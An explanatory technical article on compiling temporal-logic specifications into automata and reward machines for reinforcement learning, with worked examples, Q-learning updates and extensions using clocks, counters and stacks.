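# Compiling formal specifications into reward functions for reinforcement learning: methods, guarantees and limits of scale

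## Why compile a specification into a reward instead of writing the reward by hand?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. Usually a person writes the rule that produces these numbers as a short piece of code, trains an agent, looks at what it does, and edits the code.

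The alternative is to write a specification, a formal statement of which sequences of events count as success, and have a compiler derive the rewards from it. Most such specifications use temporal logic, a family of logics for statements about order in time. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed using it to prove programs correct, including programs such as operating systems that should never halt and so have no final output to check. He identified two main kinds of property to prove: invariance, where something holds throughout the execution, and eventuality, where one situation must eventually follow another. Robot tasks divide similarly into things the robot must never do and things it must get done.

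### The learning problem

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines an MDP by a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, an initial state s₀ and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A run is the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … produced as the agent acts. A policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the run so far. Many policies use only the latest state.

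A reward function assigns a number to each transition, so an infinite run produces an infinite stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … Two common ways to reduce this stream to one number are the discounted sum and the limit average. The discounted sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The limit average is the average reward per step as the number of steps goes to infinity. The two can differ greatly. A single reward of 1 for finishing a task after k steps has a discounted sum of γᵏ but a limit average of zero, while a reward of 1 on every tenth step has a limit average of 0.1 however late the pattern begins. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum, or the long-run average of expected rewards, over the runs it produces.

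Q-learning is the textbook algorithm for the discounted case. It keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the discounted reward that follows from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes a in s, receives r and lands in s′, the algorithm moves that entry a fraction α of the way towards a fresh estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b)], where the maximum runs over the actions b.

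The policy then picks the action with the largest entry. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever, and the learning rate α shrinks at a suitable pace. The algorithm does not require P. The proof assumes that the values are stored in a table, and convergence can fail when they are stored another way, such as in the neural networks that most modern systems use.

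### Propositions, temporal operators and automata

A specification is written in terms of propositions, statements such as "the robot is at q" that are either true or false in a given state, so it does not have to mention coordinates or joint angles. The labelling function L is a program that takes a state and returns the set of propositions true there. In one robot-navigation language, the proposition "reach x" is true when every coordinate of the robot's position is within distance 1 of the corresponding coordinate of x. Applied to each state in a run, L gives a sequence of labels, such as {}, {}, {q}, {}, {p}, and whether the run satisfies the specification depends only on that sequence. The same formula can therefore be used in any environment whose labelling function uses the same propositions.

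Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from propositions, the connectives "not", "and" and "or", and a few operators about time. Shao's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2025), uses letters for the operators, while other authors use geometric symbols.

| Operator | Notation | When it is true | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| next | X φ or ○φ | φ holds at the following step | X q: the robot is at q one step from now |
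| eventually | F φ or ◇φ | φ holds now or at some later step | F q: the robot gets to q sooner or later |
| always | G φ or □φ | φ holds now and at every later step | G (not O): the robot never enters O |
| until | φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | (not O) U q: the robot reaches q and keeps out of O before it does |

Only "next" and "until" are basic. "Eventually φ" abbreviates "true until φ", and "always φ" abbreviates "not eventually not φ".

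Standard LTL describes infinite sequences. LTLf, a version for finite sequences, has the same syntax, but some formulas change meaning in ways that are easy to miss. Over an infinite sequence, "always eventually q" requires the robot to return to q infinitely often, which is a natural way to specify a patrol. Over a finite sequence, the same formula holds exactly when q is true at the last step, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). The same is true of "eventually always q", which is a stronger requirement over infinite sequences. Whoever writes a specification has to decide which kind of sequence it describes, and tasks without an end need separate methods to turn them into rewards.

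The compiler represents a formula as a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states, one of them initial and some accepting. The automaton reads a sequence of labels one at a time, and a fixed table gives the next state from the current state and the label just read. It accepts a finite sequence if it ends in an accepting state. An automaton for "eventually q" needs only two states. It starts in "not yet", moves to the accepting state "seen" on the first label that contains q, and stays there. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton, but the converse is false. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example of sequences of even length, which a two-state automaton recognises but no LTLf formula can describe.

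### A task to carry through

The example used from here on comes from Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, without the fuel limit they attach to it. A robot must reach a place q, then reach a place p, and never enter an obstacle O on the way. They suggest a quadcopter that flies to q, takes a photograph and returns to its owner at p while avoiding a building. In LTL:

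(not O) U (q and ((not O) U p))

The outer "until" keeps the robot out of O until it reaches q, and the inner one then keeps it out of O until it reaches p. An "until" does not itself require its left-hand formula to hold at the step where its right-hand side becomes true, so the formula alone would allow p to lie inside the obstacle. The example therefore assumes that q and p are separate places outside O. The robot may pass through p on the way to q, but this does not count as the required visit to p after q. Once the robot has made that visit, the formula requires nothing more.

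### The same task as a hand-written reward

Anyone coding this task directly has to choose numbers, starting with how to weigh its parts against each other. Suppose the reward is 10 for reaching p after q, minus a penalty c for each step inside O, with a discount factor of 0.95. From q, a safe path to p takes 20 steps. A shortcut takes 8, but its fourth and fifth steps lie inside O. Measured from q, the safe path is worth 10 × 0.95²⁰, about 3.58, and the shortcut is worth 10 × 0.95⁸, about 6.63, less roughly 1.59c. If c is below about 1.92, the best policy takes the shortcut through O.

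Making the penalty very large does not solve the problem. Suppose the floor is slippery and even the safe path carries a 5 per cent chance of sliding into O. A penalty of 1,000 then reduces the expected return by at least 17.9, far more than the 3.58 available at the end, so the best policy is to stay at q forever. That policy never completes the task, although the safe path would complete it with 95 per cent probability. The acceptable range for c therefore depends on path lengths and slip probabilities, which the person writing the reward may well not know.

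The reward also has to account for the order of the visits. If the coder adds a reward of 1 for being at q, a robot can collect it on every second step by stepping out of q and back again, for a discounted total of about 10.3, compared with 4.58 for going on to p. The coder can prevent this by adding a flag that records whether the robot has already been to q, so that the code gives the reward only once. The flag also has to be part of the state the robot observes, because otherwise a robot halfway between the two places cannot tell which one to head for.

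Partial credit is also hard to design by hand. An untrained agent rewarded only on completion gets a long series of zeros and has nothing to learn from, so coders add credit for moving closer to q, or for reaching q without yet reaching p. But credit for reducing the straight-line distance to p can lead the robot right up to the near side of the obstacle, when the way around it starts by moving away from p. Jothimurugan and colleagues add the case of a subgoal that the agent can achieve in several ways, and observe that all these decisions become much harder as tasks grow and are nested inside one another.

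Experts make mistakes when they write rewards by hand. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 per cent had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. They also asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, and could eat only when it was not thirsty. The reward function needed only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty, yet 53 per cent of the experts wrote one whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. For example, if the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is at least as high as the reward for either state in which the agent is not hungry, the agent does best to stay at the water and drink. Booth and colleagues traced some of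 the errors to experts judging each state and action separately, although the learner maximises the accumulated sum. The reward for the shuttling robot at q has the same flaw.

Trial and error is still the normal way to design a reward, according to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026). Shi and Knox keep the weighted sum of reward terms but propose setting the weights by repeatedly asking a person which of two outcomes they prefer. Other researchers have a large language model write the reward code, then revise it after receiving a report on the resulting policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of these systems, reports that their rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. In an example from *RDA* (2026), which describes one such system, a humanoid robot trained with a human-written reward reaches the box it should deliver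 but gets no further.

The same comparison also shows that a high score can mean little. Two of its authors rated video clips of the trained policies. In a suite of simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies, one hopping backwards and one rocking in place, earned comparable rewards. With two raters this is a small study, but the scripted policies alone show that the benchmark rewards do not fully specify walking or crawling. Writing better rewards does not remove that problem, because the improvement is itself measured with a hand-written reward.

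A specification can be used to check a policy's behavior independently of the reward that trained it. The formula for q, p and O contains no weights, and anyone can check a finished run against it. But a specification covers only what its author thought to include. One policy in the comparison scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons. A formula would rule that out only if it included a proposition about force.

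### From formula to policy

The specification-to-reward pipeline covers every step from the formula to the trained policy. Its aim is to maximise the satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run of the policy meets the specification. In the slippery floor example above, this probability is 0.95 for walking the safe path and 0 for standing at q.

When the environment is fully known, classical reactive synthesis can already compute a policy from a specification. The user supplies the formula and the complete MDP, including its transition probabilities P, and an algorithm computes a policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The theory is mature and has good software. But P is often unknown, and Jothimurugan and colleagues note that synthesis algorithms typically rely on exhaustive search, which rules them out for robots with continuous positions and velocities.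 A reinforcement learner needs only a simulator with two functions, one that resets the environment and one that takes an action and returns the next state. The real robot can serve as the simulator. The compiler must also choose rewards without knowing P, and those rewards should be correct for any P, which the hand-picked penalty c was not.

Alur and colleagues describe the approach common to most of the literature in four steps:

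1. Translate the specification into an automaton that accepts exactly the label sequences that satisfy it.
2. Combine the automaton with the environment into a product MDP, whose states pair an environment state with an automaton state.
3. Attach rewards to the transitions of the product so that a high discounted sum or limit average corresponds to acceptance, in some versions by way of a reward machine, an automaton that emits a reward at each step.
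4. Run an off-the-shelf learner such as Q-learning on the result.

The second step serves the same purpose as the hand-coder's flag. A reward for a temporal formula depends on what happened earlier in the run, and *Do It for HER* (2026) explains that classical learning methods do not apply directly to such rewards. Adding the automaton state to the state supplies the necessary history. New pipelines still use this construction. Both *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) and *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) build the product before learning starts.

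The compiler still has to choose numerical rewards in the third step. Alur and colleagues write that the accumulated reward in this step "(roughly) captures acceptance by the automaton", and they prove that certain kinds of exact translation into rewards are impossible for some LTL specifications.

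## How does a formula about a finite task become a reward?

Compilation is simplest when a finite part of the run decides the outcome. In the running example, the outcome is final once the run either reaches p after q or enters O before then.

### From formula to automaton

The translation relies on a rule that splits "until" into a condition on the current step and a condition on the rest of the run. The formula φ U ψ holds now exactly when ψ holds now, or φ holds now and φ U ψ holds at the next step. With this rule the compiler can work out, after each label, what the remaining labels must satisfy.

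Write B for (not O) U p, so that the whole formula, A, is (not O) U (q and B). Suppose A has to hold from the current step on. If the label is {} or {p}, A has to hold from the next step on. If the label is {O}, the run can no longer satisfy the formula, because neither q nor (not O) holds. If the label is {q}, either B or A has to hold from the next step on, depending on whether this visit to q or a later one is the one that counts. When only B has to hold, {p} completes the task, {O} makes it fail, and {} and {q} leave B still to be satisfied.

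An automaton in which one label can lead to several states, as {q} does here, is nondeterministic. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, give an algorithm that builds such an automaton from any formula in LTLf or in LDLf, a more expressive logic that combines LTLf with regular expressions. A standard construction then makes the automaton deterministic by keeping track of every state it could be in at once. For A, this produces six sets of possible states. Three of them include the state in which nothing remains to be satisfied, and because success is permanent the compiler can merge these three into one. That leaves four states:

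| Current state | {} | {q} | {p} | {O} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting for q | waiting for q | waiting for p | waiting for q | failed |
| waiting for p | waiting for p | waiting for p | done | failed |
| done | done | done | done | done |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

"Waiting for q" is the initial state and "done" is the only accepting one.

The table has four columns because q, p and O do not overlap. Without information about the map, a compiler has to fill in a column for each of the eight subsets of {q, p, O}. The extra columns can reveal loopholes that are harder to notice in the formula. For example, on the label {p, O}, the automaton moves from "waiting for p" to "done", which is the loophole that allows p to lie inside the obstacle.

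Software can convert LTL or LTLf formulas into automata. *Lecture 2*, a set of university slides on reward machines by Alechina and Logan, lists several programs that do this, including Spot, LTLf2DFA, Lydia and Owl. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but in practice it is usually much smaller.

### From automaton to reward machine

An automaton only accepts or rejects, and the learner needs numbers, so the compiler turns the automaton into a reward machine. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define what they call a simple reward machine by five components:

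- U, a finite set of states
- u₀, the initial state, which belongs to U
- F, a finite set of terminal states outside U, where the machine stops
- δᵤ, the update function, which takes a state in U and a label and returns the next state, in U or F
- δᵣ, the reward function, which takes a state in U and a label and returns a number

In the running example, U contains "waiting for q" and "waiting for p", and F contains "done" and "failed". The first two rows of the table define the update function. The reward function returns 1 when the state is "waiting for p" and the label is {p}, and 0 otherwise.

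In a general reward machine, each state outputs a reward function over the environment's transitions instead of a single number. Such a machine could penalize the robot for the energy each movement uses, at one rate before the robot reaches q and at another afterwards. An ordinary reward function is a general reward machine with one state.

The terminal states affect how much reward the robot receives. In 2019, *LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, gave a construction without them, in which the machine gives the reward at every step where the labels so far satisfy the formula. If the run continues after "done", the robot therefore receives 1 on every later step too. In the running example this does not change the best policy, because it multiplies the value of every policy by the same factor, 1/(1 − γ). But it matters for other formulas. The labels so far satisfy "never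 enter O" from the first step, so the robot receives 1 for each step it stays out of O, and a reward meant for finishing a safe run encourages the robot to prolong it. In Camacho and colleagues' example, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. To prevent the robot from collecting the reward twice, they add a clause to the formula under which the robot, once it has the coffee, may be at the office only at the final step.

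Alechina and Logan suggest, as one possibility, a reward of −∞ for entering a failed state. On the slippery floor described earlier, this causes the same problem as the very large hand-picked penalty. Any policy with some chance of sliding into O has an expected reward of −∞, so standing at q forever has a higher expected reward than walking the safe path. With a reward of 0 for failure, the safe path is worth more than standing still however slippery the floor is, because only completing the task earns a reward.

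### The product MDP and its simulator

A state of the product MDP is a pair (s, u), where s is a state of the environment and u a state of the machine. The actions are those of the environment. The probability that action a leads from (s, u) to (s′, u′) is

P(s, a, s′) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

and the reward for that transition is δᵣ(u, L(s′)). All the randomness comes from the environment. Once s′ is known, the table fixes the next machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues let the labelling function look at the whole transition (s, a, s′) instead of s′ alone, which makes it easier to write propositions about events, such as a door opening.

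This definition contains P, but Q-learning needs only samples, and a short program wrapped around the environment's simulator can supply them. To reset the product, the program resets the environment, sets u to u₀ and returns the pair. To take a step with action a, it does the following:

1. Call the environment's step function with a and receive s′.
2. Run the labelling function on s′.
3. Look up the next machine state u′ and the reward in the machine's tables.
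4. Store u′, and return (s′, u′) and the reward to the learner.

Alur and colleagues treat this wrapper as the simplest case of what they call a sampling-based reduction. In such a reduction, a designer may enlarge the state and replace the reward, but no choice may depend on the transition probabilities P, and the new simulator may use the old one only by calling it. The same wrapper therefore works for any P. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, add that nobody has to construct the whole product. The learner acts as if its environment were the product, and its table needs entries only for the pairs it encounters.

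The starting state is easy to mishandle because the wrapper reads only the labels of states the robot arrives in. If the robot starts at q, that counts as a visit under the formula but not in the machine. Feeding the machine L(s₀) once at every reset fixes this.

Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy has the same expected discounted reward in the product as in the original environment with the reward machine running alongside. Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem therefore applies to the product, and under its conditions Q-learning finds the best policy for the machine's reward. To follow that policy after training, the robot has to keep running the labelling function and the machine, because the policy's action depends on u as well as s.

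### A corridor of five cells

For example, suppose the robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, going one cell left or right at each step. Place q is cell 0, place p is cell 4, and there is no obstacle. The robot starts in cell 2, and the discount factor is 0.9.

The best policy walks two cells left to q and then four cells right to p. It receives the reward of 1 on its sixth step, which five factors of 0.9 discount, so the start is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. After the visit to q, cell 2 is only two steps from the end and is worth 0.9. In general a pair that is k steps from completion is worth 0.9 to the power k − 1:

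| Machine state | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting for q | – | 0.656 | 0.590 | 0.531 | 0.478 |
| waiting for p | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 | – |

The dashes mark pairs that cannot occur, because arriving in cell 0 always ends the wait for q, and arriving in cell 4 after that ends the task. Values rise towards the left in the top row and towards the right in the bottom row, so the best move from cell 2 depends on the machine state.

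Q-learning has to discover these values from experience. Suppose all its entries start at 0 and the learning rate α is 1, which is safe here because the moves are not random. The first time the robot walks the shortest route, the first five updates change nothing, because the reward is 0 and so are the entries for the next pair. Only the last step has an effect:

Q((3, waiting for p), right) ← 1

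On a second walk along the same route, the step before it has something to draw on:

Q((2, waiting for p), right) ← 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The third walk sets the entry for moving right from cell 1 to 0.81, and the fourth sets the one for cell 0 to 0.729. On the fifth walk the value crosses from one machine state to the other:

Q((1, waiting for q), left) ← 0 + 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656

Moving left from cell 1 earns no reward itself, but it gains value because it takes the robot to a pair from which the learner has already learned to finish. On the sixth walk, this value reaches the start, where the entry for moving left becomes 0.590.

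In a random environment α has to be smaller, which makes the values spread much more slowly. With α at 0.5, the entry for moving left from the start is only 0.009 after the same six walks. The first success also takes a while, because a robot that moves left or right at random, and stays put when it hits an end wall, needs 34 steps on average to complete a task that can be done in six. On a larger map, the robot may never complete the task.

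The start state has a value of 0.59, even though the best policy is certain to complete the task, because a discounted reward measures speed as well as success. Speed and success don't conflict in the corridor, but they can when a quicker route is riskier.

### Which specifications qualify

Neither the reward machine nor the wrapper depends on the language in which the specification was written. Camacho and colleagues therefore proposed translating all specification languages into reward machines, as a "lingua franca", and writing learning algorithms for reward machines only. Different applications suit different specification languages, and writing a separate learning algorithm for each would be a great deal of work.

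A specification qualifies if some deterministic finite automaton accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy it. Such sets of sequences are called regular languages. Every formula of LTLf and LDLf qualifies, and so does every regular expression. As a regular expression, the running example is

(not O)* ; q ; (not O)* ; p ; true*

where the semicolon means "followed by" and the star means "repeated any number of times, possibly none". It is a version of a pattern that De Giacomo and Vardi call ordered occurrence, with the obstacle added. Camacho and colleagues also include past LTL, whose operators look backwards from the current step. In past LTL the condition for a reward could be that the robot is at p now, was at q at some earlier step and has never been in O. That is a natural way to think about rewards, although this version would pay again at every later visit to p. Parts of two other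 languages qualify as well: TLA+, which engineers use to design concurrent systems, and Golog, a language for programming agents.

Only some formulas of standard LTL, which is interpreted over infinite sequences, qualify. A formula is co-safe if every run that satisfies it does so after finitely many steps, whatever happens next. The running example is co-safe, so its automaton is the same over infinite sequences as over finite ones. A formula is safe if every run that violates it does so after finitely many steps, as with "never enter O". "Always eventually q" is neither, because after any finite number of steps the robot could still go on to satisfy or violate it, so a finite task automaton has no step at which to give the reward. A finite automaton also cannot express some conditions on finite sequences, such as visiting p exactly as many times as q, because it cannot keep an unlimited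 count. Alechina and Logan describe later extensions that add a stack or counters for such cases.

Camacho and colleagues also allow several formulas at once, each with its own reward. The machine runs all the automata side by side and outputs the sum of the rewards for the formulas currently satisfied. To encourage the robot to visit a charging station as well, someone could add "eventually at the charger" with a reward of 0.2. The automaton for that formula has two states, so the combined machine has at most 4 × 2 = 8 states.

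They prove that, after every possible history, the combined machine gives exactly the reward prescribed by the list of formulas and rewards. The proof covers only the translation, so the list itself can still be poorly chosen. A single formula needs no weighting, but with two, someone again has the difficult job of weighing one part of the task against another, such as deciding whether a visit to the charger is worth 0.2 or 2.

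### From rewarded formulas to reward machines

Researchers attached rewards to temporal formulas before the idea was used in reinforcement learning. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove's *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) starts from a decision process in which a person has specified history-dependent rewards by attaching values to temporal formulas. Its algorithm automatically constructs an equivalent MDP with ordinary rewards, so that standard methods can compute the best policy. Designers could already do this by adding history to the state themselves, but it was often difficult to decide how much to add. The formulas in that work referred to the past. In 2006, Thiébaux and colleagues proposed a forward-looking logic with a special symbol for giving a reward.

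Brafman and colleagues returned to the problem after De Giacomo and Vardi had worked out the theory of LTLf and LDLf, which provided a cleaner way to build the automata. They use LDLf to express twelve reward patterns from the two earlier papers, some of which differ only slightly. One pattern rewards every arrival at a goal that follows a command, another rewards only the first arrival, and a third rewards the goal at most once every k steps.

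De Giacomo and colleagues then moved the construction from planning to learning. They called their version a "restraining bolt", after the device that droid owners in *Star Wars* attach to limit what a droid can do. An agent already has its own task and reward, and a separate authority adds a specification in LTLf or LDLf. The agent and the authority may observe different things. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party and knows where the guests are. The authority requires one drink and one snack for each guest and no alcohol for minors, so its propositions concern identity and age, which the robot does not observe. The robot receives only an additional reward and the state of the specification's automaton.

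The restraining bolt adds a reward to the agent's own but, despite its name, does not block any action. The agent maximises the total, so it obeys the bolt only if the bolt's reward is large enough. De Giacomo and colleagues expect the authority to know the rough size of the agent's original rewards and to scale the bolt's rewards to match, but they do not cover how to choose the scaling factor.

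Reward machines appeared in the same year, motivated by a different concern. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) pointed out that researchers usually hide the reward function from the learner, even though a programmer has written it and could share it. They proposed writing the function as a reward machine, which makes its stages visible, and they drew their machines by hand. The machine for the coffee task has the same four states as the running example: waiting for the coffee, waiting for the office, done and failed. A learner with access to the machine can work out what any movement would have earned in each state, so it can learn about all the stages from a single step. A year later, Camacho and colleagues combined the two lines of work, so that people write the task as a formula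 and the learner receives it as a reward machine.

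## Why do the resulting policies need memory, and how much can an automaton supply?

In the corridor, with q in cell 0 and p in cell 4, the robot should move left from cell 2 before it visits q and right afterwards. A policy that sees only the robot's position has to use the same rule both times. If it always moves left from cell 2, the robot reaches q but turns back whenever it returns to cell 2, so it never gets to p. If it always moves right from cell 2, the robot never gets to q. Every deterministic policy based only on position therefore satisfies the specification with probability 0.

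A policy without memory can complete the task with probability 1 if it moves at random. If it goes left or right with equal chance in the three inner cells and turns back at the two ends, the robot takes 12 steps on average to reach q and another 16 to reach p. The total is 28, compared with 6 for a policy with one bit of memory. (The earlier figure of 34 includes moves into the end walls.) Choosing the best odds for each cell lowers the average only to about 27.7. With a discount factor of 0.9, the random policy has a value of 0.148, compared with 0.590 for the six-step policy. If every step carried a 1 per cent chance of a breakdown, the random policy would finish with probability 0.77 and the six-step policy with probability 0.94.

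Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, tested whether an agent learns better when it can see the memory, which here is the state of a program that tracks its progress. The agent had to visit the letters A, B, C and D in order in a small grid, and failed if it visited one out of order. When the agent could see the program's state, Q-learning found, within 1,000 episodes, a policy that always succeeded. RMLGym, an earlier system, computes rewards with the same kind of program but hides its state, and its agent did not learn the task reliably. The first agent also received extra rewards for progress, but these do not explain the difference, because a version without them also succeeded.

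### From the product to a controller

A finite-memory policy has a finite set of memory values, a starting value, a rule that updates the memory after each step, and a rule that picks an action from the current state and memory value. In a policy learned on the product MDP, the memory values are the machine's states, the starting value is u₀, the update rule is δᵤ applied to the latest label, and the action rule is the learned policy π(s, u). After training, the controller doesn't need the reward function δᵣ. For the corridor, the controller consists of one bit of memory and two rules: move left while waiting for q, and move right while waiting for p.

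The policy π is memoryless on the product because it looks only at the current pair (s, u). Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, state the general result that a memoryless policy with the highest probability of acceptance in the product becomes a finite-memory policy with the highest satisfaction probability in the environment. For a deterministic automaton, this holds because each run of the environment corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability, and the automaton accepts the product run exactly when the environment run satisfies the specification. A policy that used the entire history would do no better, because the product always has a best policy that needs only the current pair.

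Bozkurt and colleagues update the automaton with the label of the state the robot is leaving, whereas the wrapper described earlier uses the label of the state the robot is entering. Their convention counts the starting state's label automatically, but it leaves the memory one step behind. When the robot arrives in cell 0, its memory is still "waiting for q", so the policy needs a separate entry to make it turn right there.

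Finite memory is enough for every LTL specification, including those for tasks that never end, as Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) note in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*. In a particular environment, a policy may need less memory than the automaton provides. If q were in cell 3, on the way to p, a robot that always moved right would complete the task with no memory. The compiler has no access to the map, so it has to provide enough memory for any environment.

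### A specification that no reward on single transitions can express

One might hope to avoid the extra memory by finding a better reward function. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that this is sometimes impossible, using a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car is either on the road, s₀, or at the station, s₁. On the road it can keep driving (action a), which leaves it in s₀, or pull in to the station (action b). From the station it can only return to the road. Nothing is random. In LTL the specification is

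(not station) U (station and X G (not station))

Suppose there were a reward function R on single transitions such that every policy with the highest limit average also had the highest satisfaction probability. The contradiction takes four steps:

1. The highest satisfaction probability is 1. To achieve it, the car drives for a while, visits the station once and then stays on the road forever.
2. Such a policy receives R(s₀, a, s₀) on every step except the two that take it into and out of the station. Two rewards make no difference to an average over infinitely many steps, so its limit average is R(s₀, a, s₀).
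3. A policy that never visits the station receives R(s₀, a, s₀) on every step, so it has the same limit average.
4. Both policies are therefore best for R, but the second has a satisfaction probability of 0.

The designer may know the environment completely and still cannot find a suitable R.

Discounting does not help either. When rewards depend only on single transitions, at least one of the best policies is always deterministic and memoryless. The car has only two such policies, which are never to visit the station or to return to it again and again. Discounting also fails in the corridor, since no deterministic policy based on position alone completes that task. The random policy that worked for the robot in the corridor does not work for the car, because if a memoryless policy has any chance of visiting the station, the car will eventually visit it a second time.

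A reward machine with three states solves the problem by recording whether the car has visited the station never, once or more than once. If it gives a reward of 1 on each step in the "once" state and 0 otherwise, the highest limit average is 1, and the car achieves it only by visiting exactly once. The paper then constructs a reward machine for limit-average rewards from any LTL specification.

### What finitely many states can record

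An automaton with n states can distinguish at most n kinds of history. Two histories are of different kinds, and must lead to different states, if some continuation would complete the task after one but not the other. In the running example, {} and {q} must lead to different states because a visit to p completes the task only after {q}. A finite automaton is enough exactly when there are finitely many kinds.

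Deadlines and bounded quantities meet this condition. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks to reward machines and includes their values in the product. It merges all values above the largest number that the machine compares a clock with, so a deadline of 10 steps needs 12 clock values (0 to 10, and "more than 10"). Q-learning still converges on this product under the usual conditions. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) adds numeric variables such as resource use, but requires them to be discrete and bounded. With a continuous variable, the equivalent ordinary machine would have infinitely many states.

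A finite automaton cannot track an unbounded count. Suppose a robot has to see A some number of times, then B, then C exactly as many times as it saw A. After one A, the continuation B, C completes the task, but after two it does not. Each possible count therefore needs its own state, and there are infinitely many counts. Nesting is harder still, because a robot that must retrace its route in reverse has to store the order of its moves as well as their number.

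### Counters

Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, add a fixed number of counters to the machine. A transition can add a constant to a counter or subtract one from it, and can depend on whether the counter is zero. One counter and two non-terminal states are enough for the task with A, B and C. If the robot sees A twice, the machine runs as follows:

| Label read | State afterwards | Counter afterwards | Reward |
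|---|---|---|---|
| A | counting A | 1 | 0 |
| A | counting A | 2 | 0 |
| B | counting C | 2 | 0 |
| C | counting C | 1 | 0 |
| C | done | 0 | 1 |

In experiments by Bester and colleagues, a cell marked A changes to B after a random number of visits, N. The agent must then visit B once, C once and D exactly N times. Over 40 trials, one counting automaton, trained once, handled every value of N tested. Ordinary reward machines needed a separate machine and policy for each value, and more experience in total. In another task, the agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each item and delivers everything. An automaton with two counters needs three non-terminal states for this task, however much mail there is, while a reward machine needs a state for every combination of stage and counter values.

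The learner still has to store a value for every combination of environment state, machine state and counter values. Bester and colleagues limit the length of an episode, which also limits the counters. With at most 100 steps and increments of 1, one counter multiplies the size of the learner's table by about 100, and two multiply it by about 10,000. With this limit, an ordinary reward machine could also express the task, using a state for each possible count. Counters make the machine much shorter to write and check, but they don't make the learner's problem smaller. To speed up learning, the algorithm builds on a reward-machine method that learns about every stage of the task from a single step. It adds updates for every counter value, and it converges under the same conditions as Q-learning.

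Counters also make machines harder to analyse. A counting automaton with two counters can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether some sequence of labels would earn the reward. An algorithm can determine this for any finite automaton by searching its states.

### A stack

Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, instead add a stack, a pile of symbols of which the machine reads only the top one. Each transition can remove that symbol or put others on top of it. In their main example, a robot has to find a treasure in a maze and return to the exit by the same route. The machine adds a symbol to the stack for each move on the way in. On the way out, each move must reverse the one recorded by the top symbol, which the machine then removes.

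The policy can see either the entire stack or only the top k symbols. With four directions and up to 20 moves, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks. A policy that sees only the top symbol has to distinguish five cases, one for each direction and one for an empty stack. In the maze, the top symbol is enough because it determines the next move on the way back.

For other tasks it is not. In one experiment by Varricchione and colleagues, the stack held between one and five symbols for paint stains, and the agent did best by requesting exactly one unit of soap for each stain. They trained five agents, which could see between one and five symbols. Agents that could see more symbols did better, and only the one that could see all five found the best policy.

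They also give a test for whether the top k stack symbols are enough. It computes the values of all states in the full product, then checks whether states that differ only below the top k symbols have the same value and the same best actions. This requires a limit on the stack's depth and a calculation on the full product, which the shorter view was meant to avoid. Passing the test shows that k symbols are enough, but they can also be enough when the test fails. In the maze, the top symbol always gives the right move, but the test fails because discounting gives a longer way back a lower value.

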